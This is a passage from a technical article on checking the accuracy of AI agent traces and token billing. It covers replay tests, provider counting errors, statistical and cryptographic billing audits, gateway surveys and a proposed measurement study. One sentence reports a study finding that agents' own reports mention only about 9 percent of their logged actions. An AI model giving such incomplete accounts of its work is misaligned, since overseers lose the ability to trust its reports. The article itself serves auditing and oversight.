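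The rate also depends on how much of each action has to match. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran two hosted models three times each on 100 synthetic financial cases. The final decisions agreed 94 to 95 percent of the time, and the sequences of tool names 67 to 69 percent. When the arguments and results also had to match, agreement fell to 45 to 52 percent. In one case, the model called the same tools in the same order and decided to escalate the problem in all three runs. But in one run it searched past fixes with a different phrase and found nothing, while in the other two it found a record of 50 earlier cases.

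### Separating errors in the trace from ordinary variation

Before blaming the trace for a different answer, the investigator should find out how much the replays differ from one another. One way is to send the logged prompt K times and ask whether the recorded answer stands out among the K + 1 answers:

1. Choose a distance between answers, for instance 0 if they contain the same tool call and 1 if they don't.
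2. For each answer, including the recorded one, calculate its average distance D to all the others.
3. Count the answers whose D is at least as large as that of the recorded answer, including the recorded answer itself.
4. Divide this count by K + 1.

The result is a p-value. If the trace is right and the model hasn't changed, the recorded answer is one more draw from the same source as the K replays, so the chance that it alone stands out the most is at most 1 in K + 1.

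Suppose the trace records that the agent opened `build.old`, but all 19 replays of the prompt open `build.cfg`. The recorded answer has the largest average distance from the other answers, and the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. If 5 of the 19 replays also open `build.old`, 6 of the 20 answers tie for the largest average distance. The p-value is then 6/20, or 0.30, so the recorded answer is not unusual.

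Testing many calls produces false alarms. In an accurate trace of 40 calls, about two could have p-values of 0.05 by chance. Limiting the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent for the whole run would require a p-value of 0.05/40 for a single call, which takes 799 replays per call. It takes fewer replays to test every call with 19, then retest the few suspicious ones with a larger, fresh set.

A low p-value doesn't show which part of the trace is wrong. The recorded answer could be false, or the recorded prompt could be missing an instruction that led the model to that answer. Recounting the input tokens, or comparing the rendered prompt's token IDs where the server provides them, can help tell these two cases apart. The provider may also have changed the model since the run.

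A high p-value is weak evidence that the trace is accurate, because different prompts can lead to the same action. As with token counts, the investigator can measure the test's sensitivity by deleting a passage from the logged prompt and rerunning the test.

Some measures of agreement depend on the number of runs. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) calculates this effect for a system that gives one answer 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent of the time. The chance that all the answers agree is 73 percent for three runs and 43 percent for eight. Unanimity rates therefore aren't comparable between a trace replayed three times and one replayed eight times.

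Harness and action replays need the same comparison, because if an output differs from one replay to the next, a difference from the trace means little. But consistent replays can still be wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's restored copies always agreed with one another but were often wrong. In the AppWorld study, both attempts under the declared settings always gave the same result, even for the 29 runs that didn't match.

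A control run can expose such faults. The investigator makes a new run in the same environment, records it with a method they trust, and replays it in the same way as the old one:

| Do the replays agree with one another? | Does the trace agree with them? | Does the control run replay correctly? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Error in the trace, or a change since the original run |
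| Yes | No | No | Fault in the replay setup |
| No | Within their normal range | Either | No evidence against the trace |
| No | Well outside their range | Yes | Error in the trace, or a change since the original run |

The record of the replay should not depend on the logging code that wrote the trace, because otherwise both may be missing the same call. Khatchadourian showed this with 48 executions by deleting the first tool call, and then every tool call, from all the records. The records still agreed perfectly with one another. A check for required tool names found the deletion in only 24 of the 48 executions, because the tools were optional in the others. A second record, written by the code that ran the tools, revealed the deletion in all 48.

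### Side effects and changed outside data

Replaying an action can repeat its consequences. If the agent issued a refund, sent an email or deleted a file, a live action replay may do it again. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's tool sorts calls that it can't serve from the record by what they might change:

| Type of call | Does the replay run it? |
|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Yes |
| Only reads data | With permission |
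| Writes data | With permission for changes |
| Affects outside systems | With separate permission |
| Effect unknown | With separate permission |

The tool treats every MCP call to an outside tool as having an unknown effect. It reports network connections during a replay but doesn't block them, so running the replay in a container without network access is safer. Shen and colleagues did this, as did Liu and Lu. Chawla and Koul recommend a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, for any destructive tool that runs live.

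Outside data can change between the original run and the replay, even if the agent only reads it. A replayed web search may return a page that someone has since edited, and a price lookup will return today's price. Neither difference is evidence against the trace. If the data source keeps old versions, the investigator can query it as of the original date or, for a code repository, check out the same commit. Otherwise, the replay has to reuse the result recorded in the trace, which leaves that result untested.

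A replay has no recorded result to return if the agent makes a call that isn't in the trace. Suppose the trace has a response for customer 114, but during the replay the model answers differently and the agent looks up customer 141. Returning the response for customer 114 would put false data into the replay. Khatchadourian recommends deciding in advance how to handle unmatched calls. When testing a trace, it is usually best to stop, because the run has already diverged.

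Some actions can't be repeated safely, even in a sandbox. The investigator can still check whether they took place, because the outside system often keeps its own records. For example, a payment company's account history would show whether a refund went out, for how much and when. Reading the history changes nothing, and neither the harness nor the model had any part in writing it.

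## When the provider's own records may be wrong

Most of the earlier checks rely on the provider's token count being correct. Agreement among the usage object, the usage report and the invoice is weak evidence that it is, because all three come from the provider.

A bill can be too high for several reasons:

- **Honest error:** the provider's software miscounts, and nobody intended it.
- **Undisclosed addition:** the provider adds text to the prompt or makes the model write more. The count is correct, but the customer pays for tokens they didn't ask for.
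- **Deliberate overstatement:** the provider knowingly reports tokens that the model never processed or generated.

An error and a deliberate overstatement can produce identical numbers, so a mismatch alone says nothing about intent.

### GPT-5.6's output counts

In July 2026, Ben_B reported in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum (*Gpt-5.6*, 2026) that output token counts were about nine times too high. Ben_B runs ChessBench, in which language models play chess against each other, so each visible answer is a single move of about four tokens. For one move, the usage object listed 21,064 reasoning tokens but 466,818 output tokens. The request had capped the output at 128,000 tokens, and the response was marked as completed.

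GPT-5.6 returned its reasoning in items of about 512 tokens, and the extra tokens seemed to come from adding the running total of reasoning to the output count again after every item. Another user in the thread, dogleg, received a four-token answer after 3,624 reasoning tokens in seven items. The correct count would have been 3,628, but OpenAI reported 18,124. If the items were equal in size, the running totals add up to 3,624 × (1 + 2 + … + 7) / 7 = 14,496, and adding this to the correct count gives exactly 18,124.

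A separate complaint fits the same pattern. In *GPT-5.6 charged me way beyond max possible tokens*, a user reports a charge for 16 million output tokens on a call whose reasoning stopped at 128,000. Those 128,000 tokens equal 250 items of 512 tokens, and adding together the running totals after each item gives 16,064,000.

Ben_B also timed the calls independently of the usage object. The worst call would have generated about 2,000 tokens per second for 226 seconds if its output count were correct. If the reasoning counts are correct instead, all 715 GPT-5.6 calls ran at 60 to 92 tokens per second. An accounting error is much more likely than hidden reasoning in several parallel streams, which could explain the higher speed but would be unlikely to produce totals that match this formula. Deliberate overstatement also seems unlikely, because the same response included the smaller reasoning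 count that exposed the problem.

Multiplying the tokens reported in the trace by OpenAI's published prices gave $112.437 for one model and $207.855 for another, matching the billing dashboard. But Ben_B estimates that the real output cost about $36 of the $320 total.

The thread's claims about older models are less certain. Ben_B reports that OpenAI billed twice the correct number of output tokens for o1, o3-mini and GPT-5.4 nano in May, but counted o4-mini correctly, with a ratio of billed to expected tokens of 1.01. But the posted totals for o4-mini, 12,054,680 billed and 9,160,567 expected, give a ratio of 1.32. An intermittent error during the month could explain both figures. OpenAI support asked for request IDs and escalated the case, but nobody from OpenAI confirmed a cause in the thread.

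Errors can also make a count too low. *GPT-oss-120b Reasoning Tokens Not Counted in Responses API Usage Statistics*, a post on the forum of the provider Groq, describes responses that contained reasoning but listed 0 reasoning tokens. The total for output tokens was above zero, so the fault may affect only the breakdown. If so, anyone who compared that total with the tokens in the visible answer plus the reported reasoning tokens would wrongly suspect an overcharge.

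### Additions that the count includes correctly

A customer can allow for additions the provider discloses, such as the unbilled tokens that Anthropic warned its counts might include. Text that the provider adds to the prompt without disclosing it may show up as an unexplained difference in token counts, but only if the counting endpoint leaves that text out.

Undisclosed changes that lengthen the answer are harder to find. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed on four open-weight models that a provider could make answers more than ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by only 1.88 percentage points. The customer receives every token and the provider counts them correctly, so the trace, a recount of the answer and the invoice all agree, even though the model wrote more than it would have without the change.

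Chen and colleagues also tested 15 live services that sell access to GPT models, and 7 gave signals consistent with this kind of lengthening. They stress that the signals aren't proof, because they couldn't see how any of the services were configured. Six of the seven scored exactly at the alarm threshold, so a slightly stricter test would have flagged only one.

### Why users can't recount hidden reasoning

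A user can recount the tokens in a visible answer with the model's tokenizer, but many providers hide some or all of the reasoning. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, as of October 2025, said that Claude 4 models returned a summary of the thinking while the customer paid for all of it. The billed output token count therefore didn't match the visible text, even when the bill was correct.

A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted* gives the example of a 300-token answer that follows 3,000 reasoning tokens. OpenAI bills about 3,300 output tokens, and possibly a few more for other hidden text. The user can verify the 300 answer tokens but must trust OpenAI for the other 91 percent of the output charge.

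Running the prompt again doesn't verify the provider's token count, because the model may reason for longer or shorter the second time, and the new count comes from the same metering system. A summary of the reasoning doesn't help either, since a provider can write the same summary for 1,000 tokens as for 10,000.

The user can still limit how many tokens the model generates. According to Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, `max_tokens` is a hard cap on thinking and answer text combined. If the reported count is above the cap, either the count is wrong or the provider failed to enforce the cap. A count below the cap could still be too high. For example, if the cap is 16,000 and the model generated 2,000 tokens, this check would not catch a reported count of 12,000.

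### The incentive to overstate

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) analyses token billing as a case of moral hazard, in which one party can profit from actions that the other can't observe. The provider sees which tokens the model generated, but the user sees only the text.

A provider can report a longer token sequence for the same text. A model might generate "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", while the provider reports four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". If the price per token is p and the cost of generating one is c, the provider earns 2p − 2c from an honest report and 4p − 2c from the false one. The user receives the same word either way and has no record of the original tokens.

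Charging by the character would remove this gain, since "Damascus" has eight characters however the provider splits it into tokens. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that, if each token has its own fixed price, the incentive disappears only when that price is proportional to the token's character count. A provider could keep its average profit margin by setting the right price per character. But it would still earn more from longer answers, and users can't count the characters in hidden reasoning.

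### A statistical audit of reported counts

Recounting the tokens in the visible answer won't settle a small difference from the provider's count. Dong and Qin's measurements showed that models occasionally generate a token sequence that differs from the tokenizer's split of the same text, so an honest provider's count can be slightly higher than the recount. An auditor needs to know how many tokens the model would use on average to write that exact text.

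*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents an audit based on this average. A trusted third-party auditor sends prompts to the provider and compares each reported token count with its own estimate. The auditor needs access to the probability the model assigns to each possible next token.

For an answer with text s, the estimate takes four steps:

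1. Choose a random number of samples, K. The researchers used a Poisson distribution with a mean of 7.
2. For each sample, run the model on the original prompt, but allow only tokens that continue the text s. This gives K token sequences that all spell out s.
3. Give sequence j a weight w(j), which is its probability under the ordinary model divided by its probability under the restricted sampling.
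4. Calculate the weighted average length of the first k sequences, R(k), for each k from 1 to K, and combine these averages into the estimate L.

With R(0) = 0 and ℓ(j) as the length of sequence j, the formulas are:

R(k) = [w(1)ℓ(1) + … + w(k)ℓ(k)] / [w(1) + … + w(k)]

L = sum over k from 1 to K of [R(k) − R(k−1)] / Pr(K ≥ k)

The weights are necessary because the restriction changes how often each sequence appears. Even with the right weights, an average of a few samples tends to be slightly off in one direction. The second formula corrects this. Its sum includes the change from R(k−1) to R(k) only when K is at least k, and dividing the change by the probability that K is at least k compensates for the times it is left out. A single estimate can still be too high or too low, but the estimates are right on average.

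The auditor then combines the evidence from successive answers. For answer i, the evidence E(i) is the reported count minus the estimate. The running score M starts at 1 and changes after each answer:

M(i) = M(i−1) × (1 + λE(i))

The constant λ controls how strongly each answer affects the score. If the provider is honest, E averages zero and the expected score stays at 1. If the provider overstates its counts, the score tends to grow. The auditor flags the provider when the score exceeds 1/α, where α is the accepted risk of a false alarm. For a risk of 5 percent, the threshold is 20.

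This limit on false alarms covers the whole audit, however many answers the auditor checks, so the auditor can stop as soon as the score passes 20. The limit holds only if λ is small enough that 1 + λE(i) never falls below zero for an honest provider.

Suppose λ is 0.07 and the provider adds one token to every answer. If we ignore random variation, each answer multiplies the score by 1.07, so the score passes 20 after 45 answers. With three extra tokens per answer, each answer multiplies the score by 1.21, and it passes 20 after 16 answers.

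The researchers tested the audit on simulated providers serving small Llama, Gemma and Ministral models. They audited each honest provider 150 times, checking up to 100 answers each time, and had no false alarms. They also simulated providers that reported up to about three extra tokens per answer, and the audit flagged them after fewer than about 70 answers. The audit is very sensitive, since three tokens are a small part of most answers. The researchers chose λ using 400 calibration prompts, and the condition on λ held throughout their tests, but a more unusual answer could violate it.

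The audit also needs the model's next-token probabilities, which nobody outside the provider has for a closed model unless the provider or a regulator grants access. It needs the full text too, so it can't check hidden reasoning. It can use answers that customers saved earlier, so a provider can't escape detection just by reporting honestly once the audit starts. More generally, *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that audits that rely on evidence from the provider can accept inflated counts.

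### TokenProv's signed records

The statistical audit tests a provider's counts over many answers, but it doesn't check whether a bill includes each call exactly once. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) describes TokenProv, a billing protocol that does check this. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify.

A request goes through these steps:

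1. The user signs an authorization that lists the permitted models and providers and sets limits on calls and spending.
2. The harness gives each call a new ID and signs a record of what it is handing to the gateway. The gateway checks the record and signs it too.
3. The gateway and the provider sign a similar record when the gateway forwards the call. The provider's signature shows that it accepted the call.
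4. The provider signs a receipt with the call's ID, token counts and charge.
5. An auditor matches the accepted calls to the receipts on the bill and recalculates the total.

Step 5 requires exactly one receipt for every accepted call and none for any other call. Checking the signatures and the sum is not enough to ensure this. In an invented example, the provider accepted calls A and B, but the gateway listed A's receipt twice on the bill and left out B's.

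| Call | Correct charge | Receipts on the bill | Amount billed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 cents | 2 | 10 cents |
| B | 2 cents | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7 cents | 2 | 10 cents |

Both receipts on the bill have valid signatures, their charges add up to the stated 10 cents, and the number of receipts matches the number of calls. The problem is visible only in the call IDs. If A and B had cost the same, even the total would have been right.

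Removing the duplicate would leave a 5-cent bill that doesn't include call B. The auditor can still find B because the gateway and the provider both keep the signed handover record, and either can send it to the auditor directly.

A signature shows who issued a receipt, but the token count in it may still be false. For stronger evidence, TokenProv can use protected hardware that attests which program ran, or a cryptographic proof that links the count and the charge to the model's execution. The proof is slow to produce, so the provider can put a commitment to the underlying data in the receipt and generate the proof only if an audit requires it.

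Du and colleagues measured TokenProv's processing overhead on five models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. TokenProv added 54 to 66 milliseconds while a request ran, or about 7 to 8 milliseconds for each of its eight model calls. Throughput was 94.4 to 107.4 percent of an unprotected system's. The values above 100 percent probably reflect variation on the shared machine rather than a real speed-up. Delaying the proofs cut the protocol's processing before the audit from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds for an eight-call request, but the total work hardly changed.

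These figures don't include the overhead of proving that the model generated the billed tokens. The throughput tests used signed receipts without such proofs. The researchers timed other proofs separately, but those covered the accounting data, the arithmetic of the charge and a link to the request, not the model's computation. Fully proving the token counts would probably add much more overhead for a provider.

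TokenProv also depends on the harness, gateway and provider all adopting it, keeping their records and protecting their keys. The user has to keep the authorization, the answer and the bill, and everyone relies on a shared ledger that nobody can rewrite.

The protocol can't detect a false account if everyone who holds contrary evidence helps create it. In 500 tests where the gateway and provider colluded, the audit caught them every time using a record the harness had kept. But it accepted all 500 cases where the harness and gateway together hid a call, and all 500 where the harness, gateway and provider agreed on a consistent false record. This matters for checking traces because the harness usually writes the trace too.

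### Unverified model names

The model name in a trace is also only reported, so it could be wrong. A wrong name can make a recount inaccurate, as in Matrix's case, and lead an investigator to attribute the agent's behaviour to the wrong model.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, a test that needs only the text a service returns. The test prompts the service for random numbers or strings. Models are poor at choosing randomly, and each is biased in its own way, for example towards certain digits. IRIS compares the answers with samples from possible substitutes and from a trusted service that runs the named model.

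The test can also detect a gateway that sends only some calls to another model. Suppose an unusual kind of answer appears in 2 percent of responses from the named model and 40 percent from the substitute. If the gateway reroutes 30 percent of calls, that kind of answer should appear in 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 40 = 13.4 percent of responses. IRIS reverses this calculation to estimate the fraction of calls that went to the substitute. For pairs of commercial models that were different enough to tell apart, it detected 30 percent rerouting in 85 percent of cases on average, with false alarms in 1.7 percent.

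A positive result doesn't prove that a different model ran. Zhang and colleagues used IRIS to compare providers offering the same model and found differences in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute these to providers storing the model's numbers at lower precision or using different low-level code for the calculations. The test also can't confirm which model handled an individual call in a trace, since it measures how the service behaves at the time of the test.

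### What users can do now

Users can't verify hidden reasoning, but they can check the records they have for contradictions. If the provider reports reasoning tokens separately, users can take each response, add its reported reasoning tokens to a recount of the visible answer, and compare the sum with the output count. A difference of a few tokens is normal, but a ratio of 2 or 9 needs an explanation.

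A cheap second check is to make a test call with a low output cap and see whether the reported output exceeds it. One user in the ChessBench thread sent the same prompt to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with a cap of 4,096 tokens. Both models stopped at 4,096 reasoning tokens, but the reported output was 4,096 tokens for GPT-5.5 and 18,586 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI charged $0.12 for the first call and $0.56 for the second. In an agent run, the auditor should compare each request's count with that request's own cap, because the run's total can exceed the cap even when the records are correct.

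Timing each call with a clock on the user's own machine also helps. Dividing the output tokens by the seconds gives a speed that should be fairly stable for one model and service. A sudden tenfold rise suggests a counting error, although the provider may also have introduced faster hardware or a faster mode.

Spending limits are worth setting because they cap the loss, but Chen and colleagues point out that they can't show whether the provider inflated the usage. Someone who buys through a gateway can send a sample of prompts directly to the model's developer and compare the token counts and answer lengths. The comparison should use many prompts because the length of a single answer can vary a lot by chance.

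Users should keep the raw responses, with request IDs and times in UTC, and download the provider's billing data regularly. OpenAI's *Reviewing API usage and costs* describes exports covering the past year and advises customers to use the cost data, not the activity data, for billed amounts. A negative row in the activity data, for instance, doesn't prove that OpenAI has credited the invoice. When Ben_B reported the GPT-5.6 counts, OpenAI's staff asked for the request IDs, timestamps with time zone, the model and whether each response had completed. Ben_B could supply these because ChessBench had stored every response in full.

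## How often the checks find discrepancies

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a random sample of agent traces against independent records, so nobody knows what share of traces contain errors.

Some large studies use agent traces or logs but do not check their accuracy. *EAIR* (2026) describes an audit of 100 traces, drawn in about equal numbers from eleven combinations of agent framework and benchmark. The auditor looked for risky interactions between agents and took the traces as accurate. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' own reports with the logs of 5,115 sessions and finds that the average report mentions about 9 percent of the actions. It also takes the logs as accurate, so an action missing from both the report and the log would not count as an omission.

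*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) reports a check in which researchers rebuilt the input files that agents had given to a simulator, reran the simulator and compared the last result with the stored report. Of 5,009 runs, 4,971 (99.2 percent) matched exactly, and the other 38 differed only in the order of lines. This is strong evidence that one harness stored one kind of tool output correctly. But the researchers included only runs with a complete log, so their check couldn't measure how often logs are incomplete.

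### Calls, runs and machines

The error rate per run can be much higher than the error rate per call. If one call in 1,000 has an error and a run has 100 calls, about 9.5 percent of runs contain at least one error, assuming the errors are independent.

Many published figures also come from a single machine or archive. The February session-file comparison covered two days of one developer's work, ArkNill's captures covered one user's calls, and the AppWorld match rates are based on 71 failed runs from one archive.

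*AI Observability for Developer Productivity Tools* (2026) reports that logged token counts matched the billing dashboard exactly for 28 Claude requests and 12 Gemini requests. This sample is too small to show that errors are rare. Even if the 40 requests had been chosen at random, the true error rate could be as high as 7 percent at 95 percent confidence.

### GateScope's survey of ten gateways

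Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial gateways with a set of measurements called GateScope in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. To check billing, they ran a fixed 25-turn conversation five times for each model on each gateway and averaged the token counts and charges. They calculated what each gateway should have charged under its own published prices, using a simpler form of the earlier cost formula, with one price each for uncached input, cached input and output.

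These are the results for GPT-4o, with OpenAI's own service as the baseline. Lin and colleagues disguised the gateways' names.

| Gateway | Gap | Charged | Expected cost | Output tokens | Input tokens | Cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0% | 2.27 | 2.27 | 201,060 | 139,025 | 67,705 |
| `a*yi` | 0% | 2.30 | 2.30 | 203,346 | 137,475 | 0 |
| `a*ix` | 7.6% | 6.53 | 6.07 | 196,651 | 140,436 | 0 |
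| `b*ie` | 0% | 2.35 | 2.35 | 208,578 | 139,085 | 0 |
| `l*ub` | 0% | 2.32 | 2.32 | 201,749 | 141,712 | 3,685 |
| `o*ub` | 0% | 8.50 | 8.50 | 365,097 | 138,762 | 0 |
| `o*er` | 0% | 2.30 | 2.30 | 199,124 | 139,649 | 31,256 |
| `o*ey` | 62.8% | 11.09 | 6.81 | 213,446 | 140,987 | 0 |
| `un*pi` | 0% | 2.27 | 2.27 | 204,763 | 142,318 | 28,501 |
| `ui*pi` | 0% | 2.36 | 2.36 | 217,790 | 139,421 | 0 |
| `z*ng` | 0% | 10.14 | 10.14 | 226,935 | 137,884 | 0 |

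Two of the ten gateways charged more than expected, by 7.6 and 62.8 percent. With so few gateways, even a random sample would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent.

The gateways supplied the token counts in the formula, so this check tests only whether they charged their listed prices. A gateway that overstates its tokens and then charges the listed price will pass. The paper also describes counting tokens locally, but its billing tables contain no local counts.

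The gateway `o*ub` had no billing gap, yet it reported 82 percent more output tokens than OpenAI's service did. Its answers may have been longer, for instance because it used another model or added an instruction, or it may have counted failed attempts or overstated the total. GateScope's test of model identity doesn't show which explanation is right. It attributed 86 percent of `o*ub`'s answers to GPT-4o, compared with 98 percent for OpenAI's service, but another gateway, `b*ie`, scored only 47 percent and reported a normal number of output tokens. Recounting the saved answers with GPT-4o's tokenizer would show whether they were longer.

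The formula also doesn't count a missing cache discount as a discrepancy. If a gateway had no separate cache price or didn't apply the discount, Lin and colleagues entered zero cached tokens. Seven gateways have a zero in the table, although six of them reported cached tokens in their responses to the same conversation. Losing the discount added only about 4 percent to the cost of this workload, but it would add far more for an agent that reads most of its input from the cache.

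The token totals don't fit the conversation the paper describes. Each request includes the full history, so every answer except the last becomes input at least once. Total input should therefore normally exceed total output, but the table shows more output than input in every row. For the baseline, the final answer would need at least 62,000 tokens to account for the difference, but the final question only asks about a favorite toy. The totals may come from a different set of requests. The billing gaps are still valid if the token counts and the charges cover the same requests.

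The paper lists six more cases of overcharging for other models. Its tables on model identity cover about 160 combinations of gateway and model. If Lin and colleagues checked the bills for all of those, the eight cases in total amount to 5 percent of combinations, compared with 20 percent of gateways for GPT-4o alone. They describe the results as a snapshot, and any of these services may have changed its prices or routing since.

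### Surveys of the token counts themselves

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the input counts that GateScope accepted without checking. They sent identical requests to the official services and to relays, which resell access to models much as gateways do. Of the 19 relays in their second round, five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. On one question, the official count for GPT-6 Astra was 36 tokens, while two relays reported 4,416. Either a hidden system prompt or false accounting would explain a fixed surplus like this.

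The count of five leaves out smaller differences. At least eight relays differed from the official count if we include the surpluses and deficits of a few hundred tokens or less that the paper lists. A difference also matters more when the prompt is short. An extra 4,380 tokens multiplies the input of a 36-token question by more than 100, but adds only about 4 percent to an agent's prompt of 100,000 tokens.

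Six relays let customers read their account balance, and at all six the balance fell by exactly the reported usage times the listed prices. One of the six was also among the five relays with large surpluses, so its customers paid for the extra tokens. GateScope's pricing test would have passed that relay.

The relays weren't a random sample, because Wu and colleagues required an English interface and payment by card or PayPal, and they looked for additional low-price services partway through. They flagged relays whose answers differed from the official model's, but when they repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 combinations of relay and model had gained or lost a flag.

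*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the input token counts reported by 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway, with counts from each model's official chat template. It found deviations at 44 percent of endpoints, but these included counts that were below the template's or varied between identical calls, so 44 percent is not the share with hidden prompts. Only nine endpoints (12 percent) added the same positive number of tokens each time. Five of the nine added a single token, which could be a harmless duplicated start token, and the largest addition was 25 tokens. The scan covered only open-weight models with a usable template, so it can't represent all 358 endpoints OpenRouter listed.

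### Estimates from engineers and invoice auditors

An engineer writing on tianpan.co says the gap between a company's logs and its invoice is sometimes 5 percent and sometimes 30, and calls 30 percent "not unusual" the first time a team checks. The post names no companies and gives no data or number of cases. Two of the causes it lists are pricing cached input at the full rate and ignoring batch discounts. Both are errors in the company's cost formula and can occur even when the trace is accurate. The range is plausible for teams that have never reconciled their costs, but it doesn't measure how often traces are wrong.

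The best-known figure on overbilling comes from Vaudit, a start-up that audits bills. Vaudit reviewed $34 million in AI invoices from 60 companies between March and June 2026 and alleged $1.7 million in errors, or 5 percent of the total. Business Today's *Anthropic, OpenAI customers overbilled by $1.7 million due to billing errors* (2026) reported the figure on June 29, and Outlook Business credits the story to The Information, a technology news site. The coverage doesn't include the number of companies with errors, so one large case could account for much of the $1.7 million.

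Vaudit has a commercial interest in a high figure because it takes 30 percent of the money it recovers. Its advertising says that 3 to 7 percent of a customer's AI spending may be recoverable. It also promotes the press coverage as "Independently reported, not self-claimed", although the articles repeat Vaudit's own number.

It isn't clear whether the $1.7 million includes charges for retries. Outlook Business attributes the overcharges to agents that kept retrying failed tasks. But in Vaudit's *AI Billing Reconciliation* (2026), the company's head of product says Vaudit treats such retries as waste and doesn't claim refunds for them, because the provider did the work. The same interview describes bursts of retries as the most common pattern the audit flags, but doesn't say whether the total excludes them.

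Vaudit's method is uncertain too. Vaudit says it recounts each request with the vendor's own tokenizer, but it can't recount reasoning that the provider hides, and most of the alleged errors involved Claude Code. Outlook Business reports that Vaudit said it couldn't independently verify AI invoices.

The refunds are better evidence, because Vaudit says providers credited about 80 percent of the errors it identified. Providers may have paid some claims to keep customers happy, but the credited claims are unlikely to have all been baseless. Vaudit also says Anthropic confirmed a routing problem in April, when Vaudit had seen a cluster of routing errors. Anthropic and OpenAI deny that billing errors are occurring and say they have seen no evidence of them. The audit makes it likely that some customers overpaid, but companies that hire an auditor may already suspect their bills, so 5 percent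 is a poor estimate for everyone else.

### Why public cases mislead in both directions

Discrepancies become public when they are large or strange. *Anthropic's Terrifying Billing Glitch Charged A Software Developer $16.6 Million* (Sohail, 2026) reports a charge that appeared while the developer's dashboard showed $0.00. Anthropic blamed a fault in its billing system and said that it hadn't taken the money, according to *后续：Anthropic 回应 1662 万美元 AI 天价账单，计费系统 Bug 导致* (IT之家, 2026). In the same month, Amazon's cloud service showed some customers estimated bills of billions of dollars, according to *A bug in AWS has caused some customers' bills to spike* (Shanklin, 2026). Few people would notice a smaller error, such as a trace that lacks one call in fifty, and a customer whose bill is too low has little reason to complain.

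An invented example shows how far this can distort the numbers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 organizations have a fault in their traces or bills, but only ten of the faults are obvious. Those ten organizations investigate, and eight publish their findings. Of the remaining 990, only 20 run a routine audit, and two find a fault.

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Faults among published cases | 8 of 8, or 100% |
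| Known faults among all organizations | 12 of 1,000, or 1.2% |
| Faults among routine audits | 2 of 20, or 10% |
| True share | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |

Published cases overstate the rate because organizations with nothing to report rarely publish. Dividing the known faults by all organizations understates the rate because it treats every unaudited organization as free of faults. The routine audits give the correct rate here, but partly by luck, since there are only 20 of them.

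### A study that would measure the rate

A useful study would start from a complete list of runs. The list has to come from a source other than the trace store, such as the scheduler that starts the agents, because a run that left no trace would otherwise have no chance of selection. The study could then proceed as follows:

1. Pick runs at random as they start, and save a network capture, the raw responses and a snapshot of the environment for each.
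2. Write down the definition of each fault and the tolerance of each check before looking at any results.
3. Apply every check to every selected run.
4. Have two people review each mismatch separately to remove false alarms.
5. Insert known faults into copies of other traces, and mix these copies in without telling the reviewers.
6. Report a separate rate for each type of fault.

Picking runs at the start matters because nobody can take a network capture afterwards. EAIR set a good precedent for step 2 by fixing its list of traces before the audit and not replacing any.

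*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures that the study could use for missing and incomplete entries. The action coverage rate is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, so a trace with 38 of a run's 40 tool calls has 95 percent coverage. Record fidelity is the share of required fields that an auditor can recover for each recorded action. A recorded field can still be false, so the study would need a third measure for wrong content.

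The true number of actions has to come from other records, which can also have gaps. *WOOTdroid* (2026) describes a similar problem on Android phones, where researchers ran two system tracers at the same time and matched their events. On average, about 38 percent of all observed events appeared only in the first tracer's record, and about 4 percent appeared only in the second's. The comparison couldn't count events that both tracers missed.

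Researchers can measure how much each check misses by inserting known faults. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) used this idea in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* to test programs that label agents' behavior. They gave agents a calculator that sometimes returned corrupted results, so they knew which tool outputs were wrong. To test checks on traces, researchers would corrupt the record instead, for instance by deleting a call or shortening a tool result.

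The table below gives invented results for 300 ordinary runs and 50 inserted faults of each type. The estimated rate is the share of runs with a confirmed fault, divided by the share of inserted faults that the checks caught.

| Type of fault | Inserted faults caught | Ordinary runs with the fault | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing model call | 45 of 50 (90%) | 9 of 300 (3%) | 3.3% |
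| Shortened tool result | 40 of 50 (80%) | 12 of 300 (4%) | 5% |
| Text replaced by text of equal length | 10 of 50 (20%) | 3 of 300 (1%) | 5% |
| Hidden reasoning overcounted in every record | 0 of 50 | 0 of 300 | Unknown |

Replaced text seems a quarter as common as shortened results, but the estimated rates are the same. The estimates are reliable only if real faults are as easy to find as inserted ones, so the inserted faults should vary in size and position as real ones do. A single combined rate would hide these differences and mix harmless errors with serious ones.

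### What zero discrepancies in 300 runs would mean

Suppose a study checks 300 random runs and finds no discrepancies. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

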